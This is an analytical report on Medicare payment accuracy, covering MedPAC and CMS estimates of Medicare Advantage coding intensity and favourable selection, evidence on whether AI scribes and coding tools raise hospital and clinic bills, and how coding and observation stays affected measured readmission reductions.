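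The two studies are only loosely comparable. In KFF's example of Mr Smith, the condition that raises payment is morbid obesity, which is narrower than the obesity in the survey. Oseran and colleagues could not assess severity, so plan members could be no more likely to be obese but more likely to be severely obese. The survey also covers only five conditions and took place a few years before the peak in coding intensity.

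Diabetes is the exception and is evidence against MedPAC's assumption of equal health, but its effect on payment is small. Mr Smith's diabetes added 0.166 to his score, so an extra 7 people in every 100 with the same diagnosis would raise the average score by about 0.012, or roughly 1 percent. Other illnesses that come with diabetes would add to this. MedPAC found that, compared with traditional Medicare, plans recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often and diabetes with complications far more often. The contracts that coded most intensively reported acute complications twice as often. Since the survey didn't measure severity, it can't show whether those complications were real.

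The survey shows that sickness doesn't explain the excess of obesity and kidney diagnoses, but the extra diagnoses could still be true. If 40 of every 100 people in both programmes are obese, a plan could record 20 of them and traditional Medicare 10 without any false records, and the gap would come entirely from more complete recording. Geruso and Layton's estimates also include both true and false diagnoses, because they count everything from useful diagnostic services to fraud.

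### The year and the risk model matter more than the method

The estimates look more consistent when sorted by year and by the risk model that turned diagnoses into scores. Kronick and colleagues, whose study supplied the obesity figure, applied the demographic method to plans' visit records. Their results for 2016 and 2021 are included here.

| Estimate | Evidence about health | Year | Risk model | Scores higher by |
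|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geruso and Layton | County averages | After 2006 | Before V28 | 6.4% in the first year |
| Curto and colleagues | Deaths | 2014 | Before V28 | 8.4% |
| Kronick and colleagues | Demographics | 2016 | Before V28 | 10.1% |
| Kronick and colleagues | Demographics | 2021 | Before V28 | 17.4% |
| Jacobs and Layton | People who switch | 2021 | Before V28 | 18.6% |
| MedPAC | Demographics | 2024 | Before V28 | 18% |
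| MedPAC | Demographics | 2024 | One-third V28, as paid | 14% |
| MedPAC | Demographics | 2024 | V28 alone | 9% |
| MedPAC | Demographics | 2026 (projected) | V28 alone | 10% |

The two estimates for 2021 rest on different assumptions but differ by only about a point. That agreement is the best reason to think most of the gap is coding, because there is no particular reason to expect the same error in both methods. Between 2016 and 2021, the same method gave a result 7 points higher.

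The choice of risk model has an even larger effect. MedPAC scored the same people under two models for 2024, and the gap was half as large under V28, which drops or reprices many of the diagnoses that plans recorded unusually often. The gap was smaller because fewer of the plans' extra diagnoses counted towards payment, not because plans had become more restrained.

The figure for 2026 starts from the 2024 result, adds 0.7 points a year for growth in coding and subtracts 2.9 points for each further stage in the switch to V28, which leaves scores about 10 percent too high. The statutory cut of 5.9 percent then reduces the excess to about 4 percent ($1.10 \times 0.941 \approx 1.04$), which MedPAC values at $22 billion. KFF gives $28 billion for 2026, but that is MedPAC's figure for 2025.

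CMS would need to cut scores by 9.3 percent to remove the average excess, but coding varies widely among insurers. In 2024 the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare's coding to about 20 percent above it. Insurers covering 16 percent of members coded below the level of the existing cut and so lost money from it. Kronick and colleagues also found wide variation in 2021. They estimated that UnitedHealth's average score was 0.28 higher than it would have been under traditional Medicare's coding, while Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare did.

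### Favourable selection is a separate overpayment

Two people can have the same accurately recorded diagnoses and the same risk score, even though one sees doctors much less often. Medicare pays a plan the same amount for either. If people who use less care than their scores predict tend to join private plans, Medicare overpays even when nobody adds diagnoses. Health economists call this favourable selection. It is separate from the effect of coding, which makes the score too high for a person's health.

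MedPAC measures it mainly from what people spent in traditional Medicare before they joined a plan, then adjusts for the difference fading over time. Plans don't create those spending records, so their coding can't affect the result. By this estimate, plan members would have cost traditional Medicare 91 percent of the predicted amount in 2023, which makes the payments about 10 percent too high. For 2026, MedPAC projects that payments will be 11 percent too high, or $57 billion. The total is $76 billion after adding $22 billion from coding and subtracting $3 billion because payments would otherwise run slightly below traditional Medicare's costs.

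MedPAC's estimate has a weak point: it can observe earlier spending only for people who switched, so it has to extrapolate to members who joined a plan as soon as they became eligible. Two recent studies of these newcomers found even larger selection effects, which suggests that the extrapolation doesn't overstate selection.

MedPAC's $76 billion equals 14 percent of what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. This percentage is unrelated to the 14 percent by which plans' risk scores exceeded traditional Medicare's in 2024.

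### The dispute with CMS staff and insurers

In January 2026 Joe Albanese and colleagues at CMS published an estimate that looked far lower than MedPAC's. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that the CMS staff took data from 2022, when the old risk model was in use, and calculated what the gap would have been under V28. After the statutory cut, scores would have been only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points too high.

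Buck (2026) wrote *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an insurer-allied advocacy group for the programme. In it, Buck contrasted "just 1.5-2%" with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10 percent and argued that the difference raised serious questions about MedPAC's methods. But the 10 percent came mostly from the old risk model, and the lower figure came entirely from V28.

Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that the CMS staff used MedPAC's demographic method, and that both bodies had arrived at 10 percent for 2022 under the old model. Paul Ginsburg, one of the article's two authors, is a former vice chair of MedPAC and so not neutral, but his point is easy to check. Adding MedPAC's growth of 0.7 points a year for four years to the CMS staff's 1.5 to 2.0 percent for 2022 gives 4.1 to 4.6 percent in 2026 after the statutory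 cut, compared with MedPAC's projection of 4 percent. The staff paper therefore strongly supports MedPAC's recent estimate.

The staff estimate also leaves out plans' reactions to the new model. Adler and colleagues expect the estimate to overstate how much V28 will achieve, because insurers and doctors can shift their effort to the diagnoses that still pay. Ippolito made a similar argument on the podcast Health Affairs This Week (2026), in response to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that used the CMS paper to attack MedPAC. He added that the paper covers only coding, not favourable selection.

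In its payment notice for 2026, CMS wrote that the minimum 5.9 percent cut was "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), AHIP, the insurers' trade association, treats this as a rejection of MedPAC's work. The decision is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because CMS also applied only the minimum cut in 2022, a year for which its own staff later calculated a remaining excess of 10 percent.

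Some insurers argue that plan members really are sicker. A study by the data company Inovalon, which AHIP supported, matched 10,287 people who joined a plan at 65 with 35,243 people in traditional Medicare. It concluded that the plan members had more disease before they entered Medicare. If that were true of all plan members, MedPAC's method would count some sickness as coding. But the sample excludes people who joined later or qualified through disability. Another paper by Inovalon researchers also found the reverse: people heading for private plans had risk scores 10 percent lower before they reached Medicare.

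Buck also cites the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, which reported that a change in MedPAC's methods nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments. That estimate covers all overpayments, most of which now come from favourable selection. The 2023 revision to the coding method accounted for a change of only 2.4 points.

Critics have a better case against MedPAC's projections. Paragon Health Institute's *Digging into MedPACs Medicare Advantage Estimates* (2024) reports that MedPAC put coding intensity at 20.1 percent in January 2024. Once MedPAC had data for 2024, it lowered the figure to 14 percent. It also lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16.4 to 12.5 percent. About half of that revision came from the first actual risk scores under V28, and nearly all the rest came from slower coding growth than it had expected.

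The projection for 2026 could instead be too low. MedPAC has only one year of data under V28 and has not allowed for plans adapting to it. Coding intensity grew faster than usual when CMS phased in an earlier model that also removed diagnoses. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that companies already sell training, coding manuals and specialised AI for V28. If these tools work as advertised, growth may exceed the projected 0.7 points a year.

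### There is no answer key

MedPAC has traced about half of the 2023 gap to diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews or health risk assessments. These diagnoses brought plans about $34 billion. The source of a diagnosis doesn't establish whether the patient has the illness.

To properly test a method of detecting false diagnoses, researchers would need patient records in which someone has already marked each diagnosis as correct or exaggerated. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, point out that no such records are available for individual Medicare patients. Researchers can compare one estimate with another, but if two methods share a mistake, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

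They make their own data so that they can test an estimator against a known truth. They start with the conditions that older Americans reported about themselves in All of Us, a national research survey in which nobody gains from reporting more conditions. Their software then deletes some diagnoses to imitate the gaps in traditional Medicare's records and adds exaggerated ones to imitate upcoding, labelling each addition.

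They used it to test their own estimators, which track how often and how early in the year a new diagnosis first appears. To correct for missing records, they look at lasting conditions that appear in a patient's records one year but not the next. In the simulations, missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare had little effect on these estimators and a larger effect on one that resembled MedPAC's. The test is limited because the researchers chose the patterns of simulated upcoding, and their stand-in for MedPAC's method lacked real payment weights and demographic data.

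Whether missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare count as an error depends on the question. MedPAC asks how much more Medicare pays for a plan's members than it would have paid for them in traditional Medicare. CMS sets its prices from that programme's incomplete records, so they are the right comparison for MedPAC's purpose. The same comparison would overstate how many of a plan's diagnoses are false, because it would also count every true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out.

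CMS audits check for diagnoses that the medical record doesn't support, but they can't show how much of the gap is sickness and how much is coding either. MedPAC says an unknown share of those unsupported diagnoses contributes to coding intensity. If doctors in both programmes make the same errors equally often, an auditor could find thousands of unsupported diagnoses in a plan whose scores are no higher than traditional Medicare's.

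## Do AI scribes and coding tools make records more accurate or bills larger?

In Medicare Advantage, the plan collects the money for an extra diagnosis, but elsewhere in American health care the clinic or hospital that writes the record usually also sends the bill. AI scribes and coding tools both work on that record. Researchers can sometimes compare doctors who adopted one of these tools with colleagues who did not, a comparison they lack in Medicare Advantage.

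### How a fuller note raises the price

A clinic bills an ordinary visit by an established patient at one of five levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on how long the doctor spent or how difficult the medical decisions were. Suppose a patient comes in about blood pressure, and the doctor renews the prescription and checks on the patient's diabetes but writes only about the blood pressure. One stable chronic illness supports a level 3 visit, and two support level 4. An AI scribe that captures the whole conversation puts both in the draft, so the clinic can bill level 4 for work the doctor has always done. In this case the bill rises because the record is more complete. But if the patient merely mentions diabetes that another doctor manages, and the draft lists it as a problem dealt with at this visit, the higher bill overstates the doctor's work.

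Hospital stays are paid differently. A payer sets a price for each diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of stay, and many categories come in a plain version, one with complications and one with major complications. A single qualifying secondary diagnosis moves the stay into a higher-priced version. More diagnoses of the same severity don't raise the price further, so the hospital gains from finding the first one in a stay that would otherwise be billed at the plain price.

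Coding AI scans laboratory results, problem lists and notes, and is good at finding diagnoses that nobody has coded. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wrote that secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which suits them to detection by software. For example, when a patient's red blood cell count drops after an operation, the software proposes anaemia from blood loss. Whether that diagnosis is right depends on how far the count fell and whether the drop mattered to the patient's care, but the laboratory value shows only how far it fell.

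Before AI, hospitals used teams of specialists to look for missed diagnoses, such as a mildly low sodium level that a doctor mentioned but nobody coded (Dashevsky, 2026, *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse*). AI makes this search cheap enough to run on every chart.

Vendors advertise these tools by the money they bring in, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association collected some of their claims in a March 2026 issue brief. One seller of coding AI promises a five-to-one return, and in case studies it credits its software with $5.3 million a year at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. A scribe vendor claims an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. These figures don't show how much of the money came from correct new diagnoses and how much from wrong ones.

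### Doctors who took up scribes at UCSF

The most careful estimate for scribes is much smaller. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) through 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. During the study, 698 of the physicians started using a scribe at a time they chose, and UCSF did not ask them to see more patients in return. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with that of the 867 other physicians over the same weeks, which removes fixed differences between physicians and any trend that affected everyone.

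Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week. The researchers valued that at $3,044 a year per physician, using Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit over 52 weeks. Commercial insurers often pay more than Medicare, so the true revenue was probably higher, but it would have to be more than four times as high to match the vendor's $13,000.

UCSF also reports these gains as 5.8 percent more units and 2.8 percent more visits. That works out to about 2.9 percent more units per visit, so roughly half of the gain in units came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each visit. The split is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

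The dispute is about the second half, 0.04 units per visit. In Medicare's fee schedule for those years, the step from level 3 to level 4 added 0.62 units of physician work, so moving about one visit in 16 up a level would produce a rise of this size. Doctors freed from typing may have dealt with more problems at each visit, recorded problems they had always dealt with, or signed notes that claimed too much. Billing data look the same in all three cases, and Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open.

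The study has two other weaknesses. First, physicians volunteered, and those planning a busier clinic may have been more likely to want a scribe. Billing in the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, which is reassuring, but physicians could still have changed their plans when they adopted the scribe. Second, the model adjusts for how ill patients were with a score based on diagnoses recorded over the previous year. If scribes add diagnoses, that score rises too, so the adjustment may remove some of the coding effect the study set out to measure.

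Insurers denied the adopters' claims no more often than other physicians' claims. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met payers' standards. This is weak evidence, since an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note. The data also end six months before Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically lowering the billing level of many visits.

A larger study in *JAMA* suggests a gain of roughly similar size from extra visits. *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the study covered 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom used scribes, at five academic health systems. UCSF was one of the five, so the two studies are not fully independent. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports added revenue of $167 a month per adopter, or about $2,000 a year, from seeing more patients. Only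 32 percent of scribe users had it on in more than half of their visits.

*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzed clinicians' comments. Several clinicians doubted that AI scribes let them see more patients, but many valued the tools for producing fuller notes and capturing the wording that payers require.

Results that health systems report about themselves are larger. Riverside Health's 11 percent rise in work relative value units is nearly twice the UCSF figure, perhaps partly because Holmgren and colleagues subtracted any rise among doctors without scribes over the same period. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the number of diagnoses doctors recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Seeing more patients can't raise a count per visit, so the records themselves must have changed, as they did at Riverside,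 where HCC diagnoses per visit rose 14 percent. Dai and colleagues argue that such rises often reflect details that doctors used to omit. That is plausible, but nobody has published a check of whether the patients had the added conditions.

### Six health systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at six health systems that had announced an AI scribe. The company, which analyses health data, measured the share of visits billed at the two highest levels.

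| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Every share went up, but the study has no comparison group of systems without scribes. The period also starts in 2018, well before most doctors had access to an AI scribe, and spans the 2021 change in billing rules. Before that change, the billing level depended heavily on how much history and examination the doctor wrote down.

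As a rough comparison, Trilliant's earlier work found that the share of physician office visits nationwide billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That is 6.5 points for one level over five years, compared with 7 to 12 points for two levels over six years at the six systems. Much of the rise at those systems would probably have happened without scribes.

The rise continued after the rules changed. Between 2021 and 2024 the share of established patients' visits that were high-level grew for every group of diagnoses, from 63.1 to 72.6 percent for mental and behavioural disorders but only from 33.1 to 35.0 percent for ear diseases. Scribes spread in those years, and doctors were also getting used to the new rules.

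Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems, and it may be right. But overstatement doesn't require a conspiracy, because six systems that install similar software with similar default settings could make the same mistakes independently.

### The trials have mostly measured time and burnout

Assigning scribes at random would address the bias that comes from studying volunteers. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. The main outcome was the time they spent writing notes, and the others included surveys of burnout and working conditions, according to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025). The researchers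 call for longer studies that measure costs and quality of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. In a second randomised trial, summarised by Consultant360, scribes reduced exhaustion and the notes scored well for quality.

Researchers could easily add billing to a trial of this kind, because the physicians in it already send bills, but they would need more physicians. With 1,565 physicians, the UCSF interval for the weekly gain ran from 0.86 to 2.75 units. Scaling roughly, 238 physicians would give an interval about two and a half times as wide, which would include zero even if the true effect were the same. A larger trial could also establish only that scribes raise bills, so researchers would still have to check whether the notes behind the bills are right.

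Better evidence on spending may come from the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where researchers are using Medicare claims to measure how scribe adoption affects the number of visits, the diagnoses recorded, visit levels and total spending.

### Anaemia in new mothers

The insurers' best-known evidence concerns hospital stays and, unlike the scribe studies, includes a check on treatment. The association's March 2026 brief analyses claims from April 2022 to March 2025. For categories of stay with more than one price, the analysts calculated the share of stays that hospitals billed as complicated. That share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others.

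The analysts then looked at one diagnosis, acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. In new mothers it follows blood loss during delivery. Doctors often treat it with a transfusion, which is reliably recorded on claims. The analysts separated hospitals where diagnoses of this anaemia rose by at least 30 percent from the rest.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
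|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals: anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-rising hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

By 2025, 83 more of every 1,000 mothers at the fast-rising hospitals had the diagnosis, and 4 more had a transfusion. The transfusion rate rose by half, though the association calls it flat. But if worse bleeding had caused diagnoses to triple, the transfusion rate should have reached about 2.5 percent. So worse bleeding explains little of the rise in diagnoses. The rest could still be correct diagnoses that hospitals used to leave out.

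The 2022 figures suggest that some of the rise came from hospitals correcting earlier under-recording. The fast-rising hospitals recorded anaemia half as often as the others that year, although they gave nearly three-quarters as many transfusions. If 8.2 percent is the right rate, catching up accounts for 4.2 points of the 8.3-point rise, and the remaining 4.1 points need another explanation. That rate is only what most hospitals record, though, and nobody knows whether it is right.

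Transfusion is also a narrow test. Even at the other hospitals, about seven mothers had the diagnosis for every one who had a transfusion, so most diagnosed mothers did not have one. The condition calls for transfusion only in some cases, according to Becker's (*Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*). Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, and a few iron tablets given on the ward may not appear on a claim.

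The analysts chose the fast-rising hospitals by their growth in this diagnosis, so that growth is not a finding, because some hospitals will always be at the top of such a list. Chance also exaggerates the trend, because a hospital with an unusually low rate in 2022 is more likely to qualify. But this selection does not explain why transfusions did not keep pace, since the analysts did not select on transfusions. The association has published a second chart that splits the hospitals differently, and diagnoses in its fast-rising group also grew much more than transfusions. Diagnoses rose from 3 to 15 percent of stays, while transfusions rose from 0.7 to 0.9 percent.

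The link to AI is the weakest part of the analysis. As Digital Health Insights also points out, the analysts did not observe which hospitals used AI. They relied on timing instead, treating 2022 and 2023 as the period before heavy AI use. But at the tenth of hospitals where complicated stays grew fastest, the share of such stays had already reached 54.2 percent by the end of 2023. More than half of the 13-point rise came before 2024. Some hospitals already used AI for billing by 2023, but the share rose at about the same pace per quarter before and after AI use spread.

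A companion article from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association comes closer, because it covers hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI. In its one example, a hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the state. One hospital, perhaps chosen because its rise was striking, is weak evidence about the typical adopter.

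### The chart audit

One Blue Cross insurer also read patients' charts from a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. Recorded anaemia there had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays between 2022 and 2024. The insurer's reviewers, working with an obstetrician, found that under 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria.

This is the best evidence in the brief because it tests the diagnoses themselves. If the charts were typical, fewer than 5 in 100 mothers met those criteria for the condition, while the hospital system recorded it for more than 23 in 100. If every diagnosis in 2022 was correct, more complete recording could explain at most 2 points of the 21-point rise, and nearly all the rest would be overstatement.

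But the audit covered one extreme system, and the insurer that did it had money at stake. The association doesn't say how many charts the insurer reviewed or what criteria it used. It also reports no audit of ordinary hospitals, which record anaemia in about 8 percent of mothers, and the same criteria might well reject many of those cases too. The audit doesn't link the wrong diagnoses to software.

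The cost estimates cover more than the evidence supports. The anaemia diagnosis added an estimated $22 million to maternity costs, but the brief says this was over the whole period it analysed, while the companion article says it was in one year. The association's national estimate of $2.3 billion, which it says may reflect AI-enabled coding, combines about $663 million for inpatient care with at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The brief analyses only inpatient claims, and it tests whether patients were treated for only one diagnosis. It estimates costs by comparing the actual mix of uncomplicated and complicated stays with the mix in 2022 and 2023, so if patients really were sicker in later years, the added cost is attributed to coding.

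### The $942 million follow-up

In September 2026 the association extended the work to the end of 2025. It estimated that more complex billing had cost Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over two years compared with 2023, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost is less than $5 a year per person.

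This time the example was major bowel surgery, where diagnoses of partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. The association says that treatment did not rise to match, and that patients diagnosed with anaemia received no more transfusions than before. The objection about new mothers applies here too, because doctors often manage a partial blockage by resting the bowel, giving fluids and waiting, which adds little to a claim.

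Luke Chalker, who runs data science at the association, concluded that AI is "identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients". Vendors could agree with this, because if patients have the conditions, AI is making their records more complete and the dispute is about price.

*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals treating similar patients should diverge. She answered that there "may be an element of correct coding" but that upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. However, a gap between two hospitals shows only that they code differently, and the one with fewer diagnoses may be the one that is wrong.

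### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association said the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools. It attributes rising complexity to older patients, the loss of simple cases to outpatient care, and changes in coding guidelines. These could explain the slow rise at most hospitals, where the share of complicated stays grew by 4 points in three years, but they don't fit the anaemia figures for new mothers. An ageing population has little to do with new mothers, births have not moved to outpatient clinics on any scale, and the new guidelines apply equally to the few hospitals where the diagnosis tripled and the many where it hardly changed.

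The AHA adds that people check the codes AI tools propose and that hospitals audit their own coding. The audited system presumably had such checks too. Vendors cite accuracy. Ambience Healthcare, for example, says its model is 27 percent more accurate than physicians at choosing diagnosis codes, according to EMARKETER's *Ambience Healthcare builds OpenAI medical coding model that outperforms physicians*. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors tend to raise the bill.

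Insurers and hospitals agree on more than their public statements suggest. At a workshop PHTI held with them in January 2026, both accepted that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread. Axios reported in April, however, that there was no good data for 2025 yet.

### Insurers have a stake in the answer too

A finding of upcoding helps Blue Cross insurers argue for lower hospital payments, but many of them also sell Medicare Advantage plans, where fuller records bring in money. In February 2025, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Providers should code all members based on risk* urged doctors to record the severity of every member's illness, in commercial, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans, and to keep notes that support the codes. The advice is reasonable and close to what scribe vendors promise hospitals. Not every Blue Cross insurer alleges wrongdoing. BlueCross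 BlueShield of Tennessee's *Sharing insights on medical claims accuracy* reports that a clinical leader at the plan told state legislators that the plan did not consider the mismatches between diagnoses and treatment to be fraudulent.

Insurers have started to lower some bills themselves. In October 2025 Cigna began to reduce many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has a similar review, according to Dai and colleagues. The AHA says insurers often reverse such cuts when a clinic appeals.

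Most of the money saved this way could come from correct bills. Suppose an insurer lowers 100 visits from level 4 to level 3, saving about $50 on each, but only 20 were billed too high. It saves $5,000, and $4,000 of that is underpayment to doctors who billed correctly. Appealing a $50 cut may cost the clinic more than that in staff time, so many of the wrong cuts will stand. The insurer can then report the full $5,000 as prevented upcoding, which inflates the metric in the insurer's favor.

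Instead of reviewing individual bills, an insurer can also lower its rates for everyone. If half of the clinics in a region adopt scribes and bill 6 percent more for the same care, the insurer can keep total spending level by cutting its rates by 2.9 percent. Clinics with scribes then end up 2.9 percent ahead, before paying for the software. Clinics without them lose 2.9 percent, although their billing has not changed, and their easiest way to recover the money is to buy a scribe.

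## How can a hospital's rewarded measures improve when care does not?

Medicare also pays hospitals partly by patient outcomes, such as how many patients return within a month. It measures these outcomes as rates, adjusted for how sick the patients appear. A rate can fall without better care if records make patients look sicker, if bad events are moved into a category that isn't counted, or if milder cases join the group. This can happen even though an individual outcome, such as whether a patient returned, seems harder to inflate than a diagnosis.

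### The readmissions penalty

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and hospitals began paying penalties in October 2012. The programme at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For each condition, CMS divides the number of patients who return to hospital within 30 days by the number it would expect from their age, sex and recorded illnesses. The economist Atul Gupta sets out the penalty formula in *Online Appendix* (2020). Slightly rearranged, it is

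$$\text{penalty rate} = \sum_k \max(0,\; r_k - 1) \times \frac{b_k}{B}$$

where $r_k$ is the ratio for condition $k$ over three years, $b_k$ is what Medicare pays the hospital for that condition, and $B$ is what it pays the hospital in total. CMS then takes that percentage off all the hospital's Medicare payments, up to a cap that rose from 1 percent to 3 percent.

Suppose a hospital receives $50 million a year from Medicare, 4 percent of it for heart failure. CMS expects 40 of its 200 heart failure patients to be readmitted, and 44 are. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.10, so the hospital loses 0.4 percent of its Medicare payments, or $200,000 a year, which is close to the average penalty of $217,000 in 2018. If more complete records raise the expected number to 44, the penalty disappears, although the same 44 patients are readmitted.

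A hospital can't easily improve its measures on purpose by recording more illness during a stay. CMS identifies patients' illnesses from claims in the year before the stay and ignores many diagnoses that appear only during it, so the hospital would have to record more illness in earlier care.

### Sicker patients on paper

Readmissions fell after 2010, and fastest for the conditions that the programme targeted. Early studies credited the penalty. They relied on adjusted rates, which Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, calculate for each month as

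$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{average rate over all years} \times \frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{expected rate}}$$

If 20 percent of patients return every month, but the rate predicted from their records rises from 20 to 22 percent, the adjusted rate drops from 20 to 18.2 percent.

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues studied 6.3 million hospital admissions between 2008 and 2014. They estimated in 2018 that the way hospitals coded diagnoses accounted for 63 percent of the reduction in readmissions, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. That leaves at most 37 percent for better care. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals in the penalty programme and 20 percent at hospitals outside it, which looks like a response to the penalty. But Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, said the hospitals might instead have been recording too few diagnoses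 before.

Ody and colleagues found another explanation for the rise in recorded illness, a change in the electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and claims for 81 percent of hospital stays that November filled it. Most hospitals switched in January 2011 to a form with room for 25, and 70 percent of stays that month listed eleven or more. Recorded illness rose more at hospitals in the programme because their patients had more diagnoses to begin with, so the old limit had cut off more of those diagnoses.

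To remove this effect, the researchers recalculated every patient's expected risk using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. Hospitals had been listing the most important diagnoses first, so the first nine reasonably approximate what the old form recorded. With all the diagnoses included, adjusted readmissions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster between the law and the first penalties than before the law. With only nine, they fell 0.54 points a year faster, 48 percent less. Over the 30 months, that amounts to an additional fall of 1.35 points, which could reflect better care or other causes.

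Readmissions also fell for other conditions at the same hospitals, and for the same three conditions at small rural hospitals that the programme exempts. Those groups started from lower rates, so an equal proportional fall was smaller in percentage points. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional falls, readmissions had fallen no more for the targeted patients than for the other groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or cut readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

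This was a completeness effect on a national scale, and it could happen without any hospital gaming the measure. It affected judgements of the programme more than hospitals' penalties, because CMS compares hospitals with one another, and their ranking changes little when every hospital's patients look sicker. About half of hospitals exceed the expected number for a given condition each year.

Adjusted rates kept falling after 2014, when hospitals had already been using the new form for some time. MedPAC still asks how much of that decline comes from coding, because payment rules gave hospitals other reasons to record more diagnoses.

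### Patients who return without counting

A hospital can also treat returning patients without readmitting them, by keeping them "under observation", often on the same ward with the same doctors, and billing the stay as outpatient care. An observation stay counts as neither a first stay nor a readmission. At one large academic centre, more than a quarter of returns within 30 days came through observation or the emergency department, according to *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*.

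*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million Medicare hospital stays. It used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the new claim form doesn't affect its results. By the official definition, readmissions for the three penalized conditions fell by 1.48 points between the period before the law and the period after penalties began. Counting observation stays as both first stays and returns reduced the fall to 0.66 points, or 45 percent of the original. On the same count, readmissions for other conditions fell by 0.76 points, so the comparison shows no reduction attributable to the penalties. Readmissions also fell more at exempt hospitals than at hospitals that faced penalties.

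Hospitals probably moved patients into observation largely to satisfy Medicare's auditors, and their readmission rates improved as a by-product. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) mostly ruled out that hospitals did this to avoid readmission penalties. Observation grew from about 2.2 to 4.0 percent of stays for the conditions the penalty targeted, and almost as much, from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, for others. The penalty gives hospitals little reason to reclassify a patient, because doing so can cut the payment for that stay by more than 75 percent, while the average penalty was 0.64 percent of Medicare revenue. The auditors were a stronger influence because they were challenging short inpatient stays. In 2013 they identified $3.65 billion in overpayments, seven times what hospitals lost to readmission penalties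 in 2022.

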